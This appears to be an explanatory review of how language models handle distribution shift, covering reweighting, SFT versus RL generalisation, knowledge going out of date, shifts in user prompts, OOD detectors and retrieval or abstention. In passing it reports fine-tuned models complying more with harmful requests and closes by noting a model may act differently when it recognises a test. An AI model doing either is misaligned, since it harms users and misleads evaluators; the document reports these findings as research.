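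Much of this advantage comes from the model rather than the examples. On the four other tasks, text-davinci-003 averaged 60.4 on the OOD sets without examples and 63.9 with them, while the fine-tuned models averaged 54.3. Smaller models gained less from prompting. LLaMA-7B averaged only 52.3 on the OOD sentiment sets even with examples, and examples never helped T5-3B.

Yuan and colleagues could compare prompt examples from the new distribution with examples from the ID dataset on ten OOD sets, and text-davinci-003 did better with the new-distribution examples on only three. The model may have used the examples mostly to work out which task to do and how to answer, which doesn't require examples that match the new text.

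Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may also have raised the prompted models' out-of-distribution scores. The in-distribution advantage of fine-tuned models was measured in 2023 and may not hold against 2026 models.

More recent work has not found a general replacement for these methods. The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* concludes that remedies are hard to generalise because they often address a specific weakness. It adds that remedies can conflict, since training a model to behave more fairly may reduce its OOD generalisation.

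### Variables that reweighting misses

Importance weighting can only correct for differences that the model can observe. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, examine variables that this method misses. Some are outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Others are in the text, but the model loses them when it converts the text into numbers.

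Suppose 80% of the writers who use the sentence "That bassline is sick" in the old data mean it as criticism, compared with 20% in the new data. If the sentence is equally common in both, its weight is 1, so reweighting changes nothing. For a model that labels the sentence negative, the estimated accuracy on it is 80%, but the true accuracy is 20%. If we knew who the writers were, this concept shift would become a covariate shift, which the right weights could correct.

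Lin and colleagues start from a "doubly robust" estimate of the loss on the new distribution:

L = E_Q[g(x)] + E_P[w(x) · (ℓ(f(x), y) − g(x))].

Here g is a second model that predicts the first model's loss from the text. The first term averages g's predictions over the new texts, and the second corrects g's errors using weighted training examples. The estimate is right if either g or the weights are right, but omitted variables can make both wrong.

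The resulting bias is the average product of two errors, the one in g and the one in the weights. Such an average can't exceed the product of the errors' typical sizes, so the worst-case loss is

L + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

The data determine σ, the typical size of g's mistakes, and ν, the typical size of the weights. The other three terms describe the omitted variables. C_Y measures how much they would improve g, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely the two errors are correlated.

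In the example with short and long reviews, the estimated error rate was 15%, ν is 1.67 (the square root of 2.78), and σ is about 0.25 if g uses only a review's length. Suppose including the omitted variables would remove 10% of g's squared error and raise the average squared weight by 10%, and that the two errors are perfectly correlated. Then C_Y · C_D is √0.1 · √0.1 = 0.1 and ρ is 1, so the worst-case error rate is 0.15 + 0.1 · 0.25 · 1.67, or about 19%.

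Nobody can measure the strength of unobserved variables, but Lin and colleagues suggest estimating a plausible range for it by leaving out some known features and measuring the effect.

The first experiment evaluated GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics. The old distribution was MATH, a public set of problems, and the new ones were two sets of altered problems, one that kept the method of solution and one that changed it. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both, and more so when the method had changed. Most of the text representations used to compute the weights gave an average squared weight close to 1, so they barely distinguished the old problems from the new ones. GPT-4.1's own representation captured more of the difference.

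The researchers then used the labels of the altered problems to find how strong the omitted variables would have to be for the bound to match the true score. This measures the size of the gap but doesn't establish its cause. If the altered problems lie outside the old support, for example, the overlap assumption fails, and observing more variables would not fix that.

The other experiments trained models to minimise the worst-case loss. Lin and colleagues generated labels for Amazon reviews from ten known features and hid a random selection of them, repeating this 100 times. The new objective improved more on the doubly robust one when the hidden features were stronger, but in this experiment the researchers knew their true strength.

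They did not know it in two tests with real labels. In one, the models rated how positive sentences sounded to readers, and the two distributions differed in how positive the writers had meant to be. In the other, the models learned to detect hate speech on Reddit and were tested on Gab, another social media site. Performance on both tests improved when some omitted variables were assumed, but got worse when very strong ones were assumed. The models were linear and used features from word lists, so these experiments don't show that the objective would help when fine-tuning a large language model.

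Tuning without target data is also a problem for this method. The best value of ρ · C_Y · C_D was about 0.8 for the sentence ratings and 0.06 for hate speech, and the researchers needed labels from the new distribution to find both.

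## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first and reinforcement learning (RL) afterwards. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made an influential claim about the two methods in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In this debate, ID and OOD are defined relative to the data used for SFT and RL, not the pretraining data.

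### A card game with a changed rule

Chu and colleagues' main test is a card game called GeneralPoints. The model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card's value once. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the OOD test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt always includes the rule. For example, the cards 1, 3, K and 6 can make 24 as (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) under the training rule and as (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 under the new one.

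In a second task, the model follows directions through city streets. It learns to give its turns as compass directions, such as "north", but in the OOD test it must use "left" and "right".

The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows OOD performance, measured by the success rate in the card game and the share of correct steps in navigation.

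| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Chu and colleagues plot the ID scores as curves. On the card game with images, SFT scored lower than RL in distribution, and none of ten further SFT runs exceeded 30%. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) lists ID gains for RL of 15.3 points on the text card game and 15.0 on text navigation. The OOD gains listed next to them are identical to those above, but the paper doesn't give a source for these figures.

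In the card game, the harm from extra SFT is clearer than the benefit from RL. If the test had 234 hands, as in Jin and colleagues' experiments, the scores in the first row correspond to 27 solved hands before further training, 8 after extra SFT and 35 after RL. The gain of eight hands could well be chance, but the loss of 19 is unlikely to be. The RL gain also depended on letting the model try again after feedback. It was 6.0 points with up to ten attempts per hand, but 0.5 with only one.

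Every run that started with RL instead of SFT failed. The original Llama model gave long, unstructured responses, and the scoring program could not extract a useful reward from them. RL also failed when the model had already had far too much SFT. The experiment therefore compares a little SFT followed by RL with a little SFT followed by much more SFT.

### The early peak in supervised fine-tuning

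If too much SFT does the damage, stopping earlier might avoid it. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, tested two models on the text card game at several points during SFT. While ID accuracy kept rising, OOD accuracy peaked early and then fell, from 17.5% to 9.0% for Llama-3.2-11B and from 19.7% to 17.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. RL then brought Llama back up to 15.4% and Qwen to 19.7%. They conclude that RL mostly restores the OOD ability lost during SFT.

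Their follow-up started RL from 16 different points in Qwen's SFT. The table shows five of them.

| SFT checkpoint | ID before RL | ID after RL | OOD before RL | OOD after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 20.6% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 500 | 32.1% | 32.9% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 47.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| 1,200 | 61.1% | 60.3% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 73.1% | 12.8% | 9.8% |

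RL raised OOD accuracy when it started from any checkpoint between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when it started from any other. Jin and colleagues explain that RL needs a mixture of right and wrong answers to learn from. In their Llama runs, it helped when ID accuracy was roughly between 40% and 80%. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's later checkpoints were also in this range and RL made them worse.

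Two things weaken the conclusion that RL never beats the best SFT checkpoint. With 234 test hands, each OOD score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the highest of many scores is probably inflated by chance. The researchers also used OOD results to find the best checkpoint. A developer with only ID data can't identify it, because ID loss keeps falling after OOD performance peaks. For that developer, RL after SFT may still be the better choice.

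The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites some studies finding that SFT before RL helps mainly when the original model is weak, and can do harm when the model is already strong. Early SFT checkpoints may be better starting points for RL than later ones with higher scores.

### Varied prompts and written reasoning

In Chu and colleagues' SFT data, every prompt had the same rule for face cards, so a model could fit the data perfectly without reading the rule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether this explained the failure. They built a "fake" version of the game where the prompt contains a new rule but the scoring program still applies the old one. After ordinary SFT, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68% on this version, close to its 71% on the original game, which shows that it could still play but was ignoring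 the new rule.

The researchers then changed the SFT data by varying the values of the face cards between prompts and adding a chain of thought to each answer. The table gives Llama's success rates.

| Training | Training rule | J, Q, K all 5 | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
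| SFT, chain of thought | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT, chain of thought, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Varying the rules solved most of the problem when face cards counted as 5, but hardly helped when they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Chu and colleagues' OOD test thus requires models both to follow a new rule and to calculate with numbers above 10 that did not occur in training. Chain of thought helped with both. RL kept a clear lead only with five cards.

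The comparison somewhat favours SFT. The example solutions came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained on the same game with RL, so SFT was copying the results of RL. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average test score, which requires OOD data. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, their RL run on Llama reached only 43% even in distribution, so it was a weak baseline.

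### Longer training, better data and larger models

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, by contrast, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that longer SFT improved generalisation. They trained models on about 20,000 maths problems with long written reasoning. Performance on several other subjects fell at first, then rose above its starting level. With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%.

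The content of the data mattered too. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B after SFT on different datasets of similar size.

| SFT data | Maths | Code | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| The same problems with human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
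| A number game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The number game, Countdown, is much like GeneralPoints, and training on it teaches a model almost no science or programming. Ren and colleagues suggest that procedures carry over, such as checking a step or abandoning a failed attempt. A model needs enough ability to learn these procedures. The smallest one tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, barely improved or got worse on every test, and its responses stayed long.

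Training on long reasoning also made the models less safe. Qwen3-14B complied with harmful requests more often afterwards, and 67.3% of its responses to them contained justifications such as an educational purpose, up from 6.3% before training. After training on the same solutions without the long reasoning, the figure was 31.0%.

In a comparison using the same problems and number of updates, SFT beat RL on all five reasoning tests. Ren and colleagues don't treat this as a general advantage, because the total computation differed and RL is sensitive to reward design. SFT also benefited from solutions written by a larger model.

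The early peak and the early dip are compatible. In the card game, more SFT on short answers made the model rely more on one fixed rule. Long solutions take longer to learn, and a partly trained model tends to copy their length before it can use their methods.

### The same number of answers

RL usually generates several answers per question, while SFT often uses only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, corrected for this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on 12 other tasks, including science and planning. RL raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question did worse than RL, whether the answers came from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the RL-trained model itself.

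The gap between SFT and RL nearly closed when SFT used as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000. Adding RL's roughly 98,000 incorrect answers closed it, perhaps because many contained useful intermediate steps. A mixture with 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than RL. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture only matched RL, scoring 42.6 against 42.5.

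Hou and colleagues attribute the effect of more data to rare solution methods. A language model labelled 138 methods in the training answers, and larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Models trained on the larger datasets also used those methods more often on other tasks.

This shows that SFT can pass on what a model has learned through RL. A developer may still need RL, though, because most of the best data came from a model that had already been trained with it.

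### Keeping old abilities and transferring new ones

A high score on another task after fine-tuning can mean that the model kept an old ability or that its new skill transferred. Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure how well models keep old abilities. They started from models without instruction tuning partly to make transfer easier to see.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same models on the same maths dataset with reinforcement learning (RL) and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after RL and 30.1% after SFT. RL's 46-point lead came entirely from the drop after SFT. On SciQ, a science test, Qwen3-4B rose from 78.5% to 89.5% with RL and fell to 51.8% with SFT, so RL's lead there came partly from its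 own gain.

Jin and colleagues' follow-up includes a similar case. Before any of this fine-tuning, Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 55.3 on six other benchmarks, a score they call the OOD peak. SFT on general reasoning data lowered the average to 51.1, and RL on maths then raised it to 54.6. Here RL restored old abilities, whereas the card game mainly tests whether a new skill transfers to another rule.

Part of RL's lead over SFT on multiple-choice tests may come from finishing with an answer that the scoring program can read. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro before training, 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing gives about 10%. A score of 1.1% probably means that the program could not find an answer in most responses.

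### Why RL may change a model less

RL can only reinforce answers that the model already produces sometimes, whereas SFT can train it towards answers it would almost never give. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that RL therefore tends to find solutions close to the original model. They measure closeness with the KL divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after fine-tuning.

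Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the original model gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and a wrong answer 10%. If RL removes the wrong answer and leaves A twice as likely as B, the divergence is 0.11. If SFT uses examples that all give B, the model learns to answer B every time, and the divergence is 1.20. Both models are now always right, but the second has changed much more. (These numbers are invented.)

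Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL and SFT did similarly well on the new task, but that RL preserved earlier abilities better. The divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, explaining 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)).

The same reasoning helps to explain why, in Hou and colleagues' experiments with one answer per question, SFT on answers from the RL-trained version of the model generalised better than SFT on answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. But adding some of Qwen3-14B's answers improved the result further, so closeness to the original model is not the only factor. RL also does not always preserve old abilities. When Jin and colleagues applied RL to Qwen-2.5-7B without SFT, its score on a safety test fell from 74.5 to 6.5.

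Shi and colleagues used a sparse crosscoder to look for the difference inside the models. This network describes the internal activity of several models with one shared set of features. SFT quickly added many features that the original model hardly used, and most of the prominent ones stayed prominent for the rest of training. RL added fewer, and the set of most prominent ones kept changing until late in training.

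They also identified a small set of features, 50 in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B, that were more active after RL on questions that only the RL-trained model got right. Switching these features off made the RL-trained models fail on 14% to 46% of such questions. Strengthening them in the original models corrected 12.5% to 56%. These figures are hard to interpret because the original model had got all of the questions wrong, so any change to its answers could only raise its score. Random guesses among four options would be right 25% of the time.

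### From card games to other shifts

The experiments consistently show that long SFT on short answers to a fixed prompt can make a model ignore a changed instruction, and that RL after brief SFT is less prone to this. They also suggest that RL usually preserves old abilities better than ordinary SFT. They don't support a general rule that SFT memorises and RL generalises, because SFT matched RL when its data included varied prompts, good written reasoning or enough answers.

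GeneralPoints is a narrow test of distribution shift. The prompt states the new rule explicitly, and only that part of the prompt changes, while the vocabulary and subject stay the same. A similar shift occurs when a company fine-tunes a model on one prompt template and later edits the template. Results on GeneralPoints are much weaker evidence of how a model handles new topics, new groups of users or changed facts, where the prompt doesn't state what has changed.

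Format also seems to be a large part of the problem for models that use software tools. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports that SFT models did much worse on simple tasks when both the format and the content were new, but not when only the content was new.

Studies in other fields mostly favour RL. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found RL better than SFT for legal translation. It also cites a study of medical questions in which RL was 8 points more accurate than SFT on OOD data. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), RL after SFT improved both ID and OOD results on DNA, RNA and protein tasks, with the largest gains on OOD data. These results make it unlikely that RL's advantage is limited to games, but they don't show how much of it would remain if SFT had equally good data.

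## What happens when a deployed model's users and inputs change?

People may use a model for years after its training ends. In that time, events happen, language changes, and new users make requests unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

### Text written after the training data

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly language models go out of date. They trained one transformer with 287 million parameters on text up to September 2017, and another on the same amount of text, including articles from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well each model predicted other articles from those two years. Comparing the results gives a version of the target drop, which accounts for articles from some months being harder to predict.

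The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. On the largest news collection, the older model's perplexity was 21.3, 16% higher than the up-to-date model's 18.4. It was 6% higher on another news collection and 8% higher on scientific abstracts. All three gaps grew over the two years.

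New words caused much of the older model's difficulty. On 287 words that had been rare or absent in training, such as "Novichok", its perplexity was about 110, compared with 22 for all words. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article. The second time, it was 76 if the first mention was still in the model's input, but 2,719 if it wasn't. The model could copy a new word from its input even though its parameters held almost no information about that word.

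A model with 60% more parameters performed better overall, but its performance declined just as fast. By late 2019, it did worse than the smaller model trained on recent data. Continuing to train the old model on new articles as they appeared slowed the decline but made it perform worse on older text.

These models were tiny by current standards. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found the same pattern in newer data, though again with small models. They trained a separate model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of text in three web corpora that together cover 2013 to 2025. For a model trained on year s and tested on year t, they calculated the excess loss

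ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

which compares it with a model trained on the test year. The excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between s and t, and was larger when the model had to predict later text than when it had to predict earlier text. Some of the drift comes from how people collect the text. The sharpest change, in 2017, coincided with Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three corpora, expanding its coverage.

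### Facts that change

For most users, a wrong fact matters more than a higher perplexity. Lazaridou and colleagues asked their models who held various government offices in 2019. Accuracy was substantially lower for models whose pretraining text ended earlier. These models failed because they had not learned the answers, not because of a concept shift, since each question stated the month and year.

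Outdated training data didn't lower a model's score when the input contained the answer. On questions about news articles from 2009, with the article included in the input, a model whose training text ended in 2008 had the same F1 score (0.47) as one whose training text ended in 2009.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of wrong answer about a fact that has changed, such as who holds an office. The model may name a former holder (stale recall) or someone who never held the office (confabulation). Only stale recall is evidence that the model once learned the fact.

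A model's knowledge may not end at a single date. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about dated events, found several partial cutoffs within one model, which it attributes to different training stages. Developers' stated cutoffs sometimes differed from the measured ones by months or years. Smaller models were less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff, and so more likely to invent an answer.

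*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of errors in legal question answering, reports that on an earlier benchmark called FreshBench, newer models were more capable than older ones, but their performance often declined faster on tasks about the future. They aren't necessarily worse than older models on those tasks, since they start from a higher score.

### Old scores as forecasts

A benchmark with questions from many years usually reports one average. Thomas and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models and found that such averages hid opposite trends on two tasks. On more recent data, the models did worse at predicting which paper a scientific text cites, but better at answering questions about the news. The news questions stop in 2020, well before the models' release, so outdated knowledge is unlikely to explain the trend on that task. The later questions may be easier, or the training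 data may cover later years better.

Whatever the cause, recent scores were the best guide to the next ones. Suppose a model scores 80, 78, 76, 74 and 72 on five successive years of data. If the trend continues, it will score 70 next year, which is much closer to the latest score than to the average of 76. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, forecasting with the latest year's score instead of the average of all earlier years reduced the typical error by about a third. Methods that took time into account also roughly halved how often a user would pick a model more than two points worse than the best one.

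Recent examples can also be more useful for training. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities. With the same number of labelled examples, drawing them only from the latest year instead of from all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year's data by an average of 2.6 points.

### Prompts from other months, users and places

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses a framework called LENS to study shifts in what people ask. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with users who got free access to OpenAI models in return for sharing their data. Filtering for English and removing duplicates left 479,000 opening prompts with the models' answers.

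They divided these prompts in three ways:

- By time, into 12 equal parts that they call months.
- By user group, according to how early a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day. This gave eight groups, with an IP address standing in for a user.
- By place, into nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B separately on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. They paired the training sets with different test sets to create 192 distribution shifts. "In-distribution" here refers to the fine-tuning data.

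Each model was then compared with a copy of the same base model trained on the target's own prompts. Both answered 100 test prompts per shift, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

| What changed | Number of shifts | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

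MAUVE compares how two collections of text are spread across a model's representation space. Its score is near 1 for similar collections and near 0 for very different ones. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96. The paper's summary gives a loss rate of 88% for user groups, but its detailed results give 87.2%.

### What a 73% loss rate means

Seegmiller and Preum report that the shifted models lost an average of 73% of comparisons. This figure doesn't measure how much worse their answers were. If one model's answers always deserved 8.0 out of 10 and the other's always deserved 7.9, a perfect judge would give the second model a loss rate of 100%.

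Two equally good models would win and lose equally often, so losing 44% of the time and winning 37% is a small disadvantage for the models trained on earlier prompts. The design also makes the shift over time milder than the shifts across user groups and places. In the time test, the competing model was trained on all months up to and including the test month, so for the last month only about a twelfth of its examples came from that month, while in the other tests all of its examples came from the target group or place.

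This difference may explain why MAUVE is a poor guide to the loss rate across the three kinds of shift. Prompts were more similar between user groups than between months, but the loss rate was about twice as high. Within a single kind of shift, MAUVE was a better guide. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the Tokyo model lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts, compared with the usual 88%.

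The results for user groups and places are surprisingly lopsided. Better data from one group can't explain them, because the model trained on the target's prompts nearly always won, whichever of the two was the target. One possible cause is a few heavy users. The researchers kept the training and test prompts separate, but they split the data by prompt, not by user. If one person filled in the same template hundreds of times, the target-trained model could learn that template in training and then be tested on it. In a manual review of 90 pairs of prompts, one template from a high-volume group did appear several times.

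But heavy users probably don't explain the whole advantage. The loss rate varied little across pairs of groups, so groups of light users must have shown a similar effect. Testing on users whose prompts were not in any training set would show how much of the advantage remains.

Another weakness is that GPT-4o, the judge, may be biased towards answers in a particular style. But it also judged the comparisons across time, which came out nearly even, so a general bias can't explain why the kinds of shift gave different results. The language filter also missed at least one French prompt from Paris, so part of the shift between places may be a shift between languages.

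All the prompts came from one free service, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. The results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on one group of customers' prompts and then offers it to another group. A general-purpose model from 2026 has been trained on much more varied prompts and should lose less performance, but the study doesn't show how much less.

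### Three ways to recognise an unfamiliar input

If a system could recognise unfamiliar inputs, it could handle them differently. Most detectors score each input by the model's confidence in its answer, the probability of the text, or the text's distance from familiar texts in the model's internal representation.

A confidence detector uses the probability a classifier assigns to its top prediction. A density detector uses the perplexity of the input under a language model trained on in-distribution (ID) text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compared the two in 2021 using RoBERTa and GPT-2, both with fewer than 120 million parameters in the main tests. The table gives each detector's AUROC for rating out-of-distribution (OOD) texts as more unusual than ID texts.

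| ID texts | OOD texts | Main shift | Density | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News in five categories | News in other categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopaedia entries in four classes | Entries in other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | Yelp reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| MNLI | HANS | Background | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| MNLI | MNLI with "and true is true" added five times | Background | 0.196 | 0.516 |

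The detectors differ because a classifier has no reason to attend to background features. If background and semantic features are independent, Bayes' rule gives

p(y∣x) ∝ p(semantic features∣y) · p(y).

The background features have the same probability for every y, so they cancel out. A sentiment classifier should therefore be equally confident about "a superb film" and "a superb blender". A density detector responds to every word, including "blender", but this makes it less sensitive to the few words that indicate a new class.

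Failing to detect a background shift is often harmless. The classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on Yelp than on its own test data, so its confidence was justified. Missing the shift to HANS is dangerous, because the shortcut makes the classifier confident in wrong answers. The density detector caught this shift, but probably because the HANS templates are unusual. It failed completely on text with a repeated phrase, since repetition makes text easier to predict.

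Distance detectors usually average the vectors for a text's tokens into one vector z, then compute

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the average over familiar texts and Σ describes how much those texts vary in each direction. *AP-OOD* points out that averaging can hide what is unusual. If familiar texts have tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar ones at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both average to (0, 0). The paper's method instead learns which tokens to give more weight.

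It tested this on a model that summarises BBC articles, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar texts. The best earlier method wrongly accepted an average of 27.8% of unfamiliar texts, compared with 4.7% for the new one. But in English–French translation the rate fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so the detector still missed most unfamiliar sentences.

### When a detector points the wrong way

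A detector can also score well by relying on something trivial, such as message length. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested detectors on models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. One detector had an AUROC of 0.919 for recognising spam, but only 0.530 when the spam and ordinary messages were of similar length.

Detectors that measure an input's distance from normal text sometimes ranked inputs backwards. On hate speech of matched length, distance computed from the model's internal features scored 0.444, so hateful messages tended to be closer to normal text than harmless ones were. The features did contain useful information, since a classifier trained on them with labelled examples reached 0.644.

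The reason is that a group's average squared distance from the reference point has two parts:

average squared distance = (distance of the group's centre)² + the group's spread.

In an invented example, normal texts are centred on the reference point with a standard deviation of 2, and hateful texts are centred 1 unit away with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance is 4 for the normal texts and 1 + 1 = 2 for the hateful ones, so the hateful texts are closer on average even though their centre is further away. Saghir found similar reversals for sarcasm-like irony and for another toxicity dataset, but not for spam or jailbreak prompts. A detector therefore needs testing on the kind of input it is supposed to catch.

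### Detection in large language models

Distance detectors need the average representation of familiar texts, which is rarely practical to compute from a large language model's training data. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) instead estimate this average from the model's final layer. They also aim to detect wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs.

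The better method measures how far the model's internal representation is from the point where a different token would become the most likely. A small distance suggests uncertainty. On commonsense questions, with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, the method had an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.632 for the perplexity of the answer. This is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one is still ranked as safer about three times in ten.

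Perplexity was also uninformative in LENS. The fine-tuned models lost most of their comparisons on prompts from a different user group, but their perplexity on these prompts was no higher than on randomly drawn ones.

None of these experiments establishes a general detector for the leading models of 2026. Monitoring a single application is more realistic. For example, the operator of a banking assistant can compare new requests with a record of its usual ones and have people grade a random sample of recent answers. The grading is essential because accuracy estimates made without labels can be badly wrong when a model relies on a shortcut.

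### Retrieval, tools and abstention

Even a perfect detector would leave the question of what to do next. Most of the methods in this field change the model, either before or during use. Wang and colleagues argue that this can't be enough. For a tolerance ε and a set Θ of parameter settings that developers could reach in practice, they define the inputs a model could handle as

R(Θ) = {x : some setting in Θ has an expected loss of at most ε on x}.

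They call the limit of this set the parameter coverage ceiling and name two kinds of input beyond it. One requires facts that are in neither the training data nor the new inputs, such as yesterday's election result or the contents of a private document. The other requires exact computation, such as multiplying very long numbers. A system can handle such inputs without changing its parameters by searching for a document and adding it to the prompt (retrieval), using a calculator or other program, declining to answer, or passing the question to a person.

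Adapting a model to users' questions about an election can't teach it who won, because the questions don't contain the answer. Retraining on newer text would, but the model would become outdated again when the facts next changed. Lazaridou and colleagues' reading test supports using retrieval, since outdated models did as well as up-to-date ones when they were given the article.

The argument about computation is weaker because Wang and colleagues sketch it without a full proof and rely partly on experiments from 2023. The Atom-Task results showed that a model can carry out much longer chains of operations if it writes down its steps, so the limit doesn't depend on parameters alone. A calculator may still be cheaper and more reliable.

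Wang and colleagues answer seven objections and concede two. They accept that their systems can fail in new ways, such as retrieving the wrong document or building on a tool's mistake. They reply that a person can inspect a document or a tool's output, whereas a model that answers from memory gives little to check. This helps only if someone checks. They also withdraw their earlier claim that such systems include everything that training methods can do, because decisions about pretraining data and objectives are made before the system runs.

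Wang and colleagues also respond to the objection that larger models will solve the problem. They agree that scale helps, but point out that no model can contain facts from after its training. They answer the complaint that searching and checking are slow by saying that a system needs to search and check only when an input is unfamiliar. But the system must first recognise that the input is unfamiliar, which is the least reliable step. They list better recognition as a research problem and offer no experiments of their own.

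Declining questions that a detector flags as unfamiliar can make a model's answers more accurate, but the model also withholds some correct answers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80 of 100 questions are familiar and the model gets 95% of them right, while it gets 30% of the 20 unfamiliar ones right. It answers 82 correctly. If the detector flags 70% of the unfamiliar questions and 10% of the familiar ones, the model answers 78 questions and gets 90% of them right. But it would have been right on about 12 of the 22 it declined. Whether declining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which is greater for a medical question than for a film recommendation.

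Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should test the whole system, including its searches, tools and refusals, not just the model. Even then, if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor sample of its behaviour in use, however realistic the questions are.
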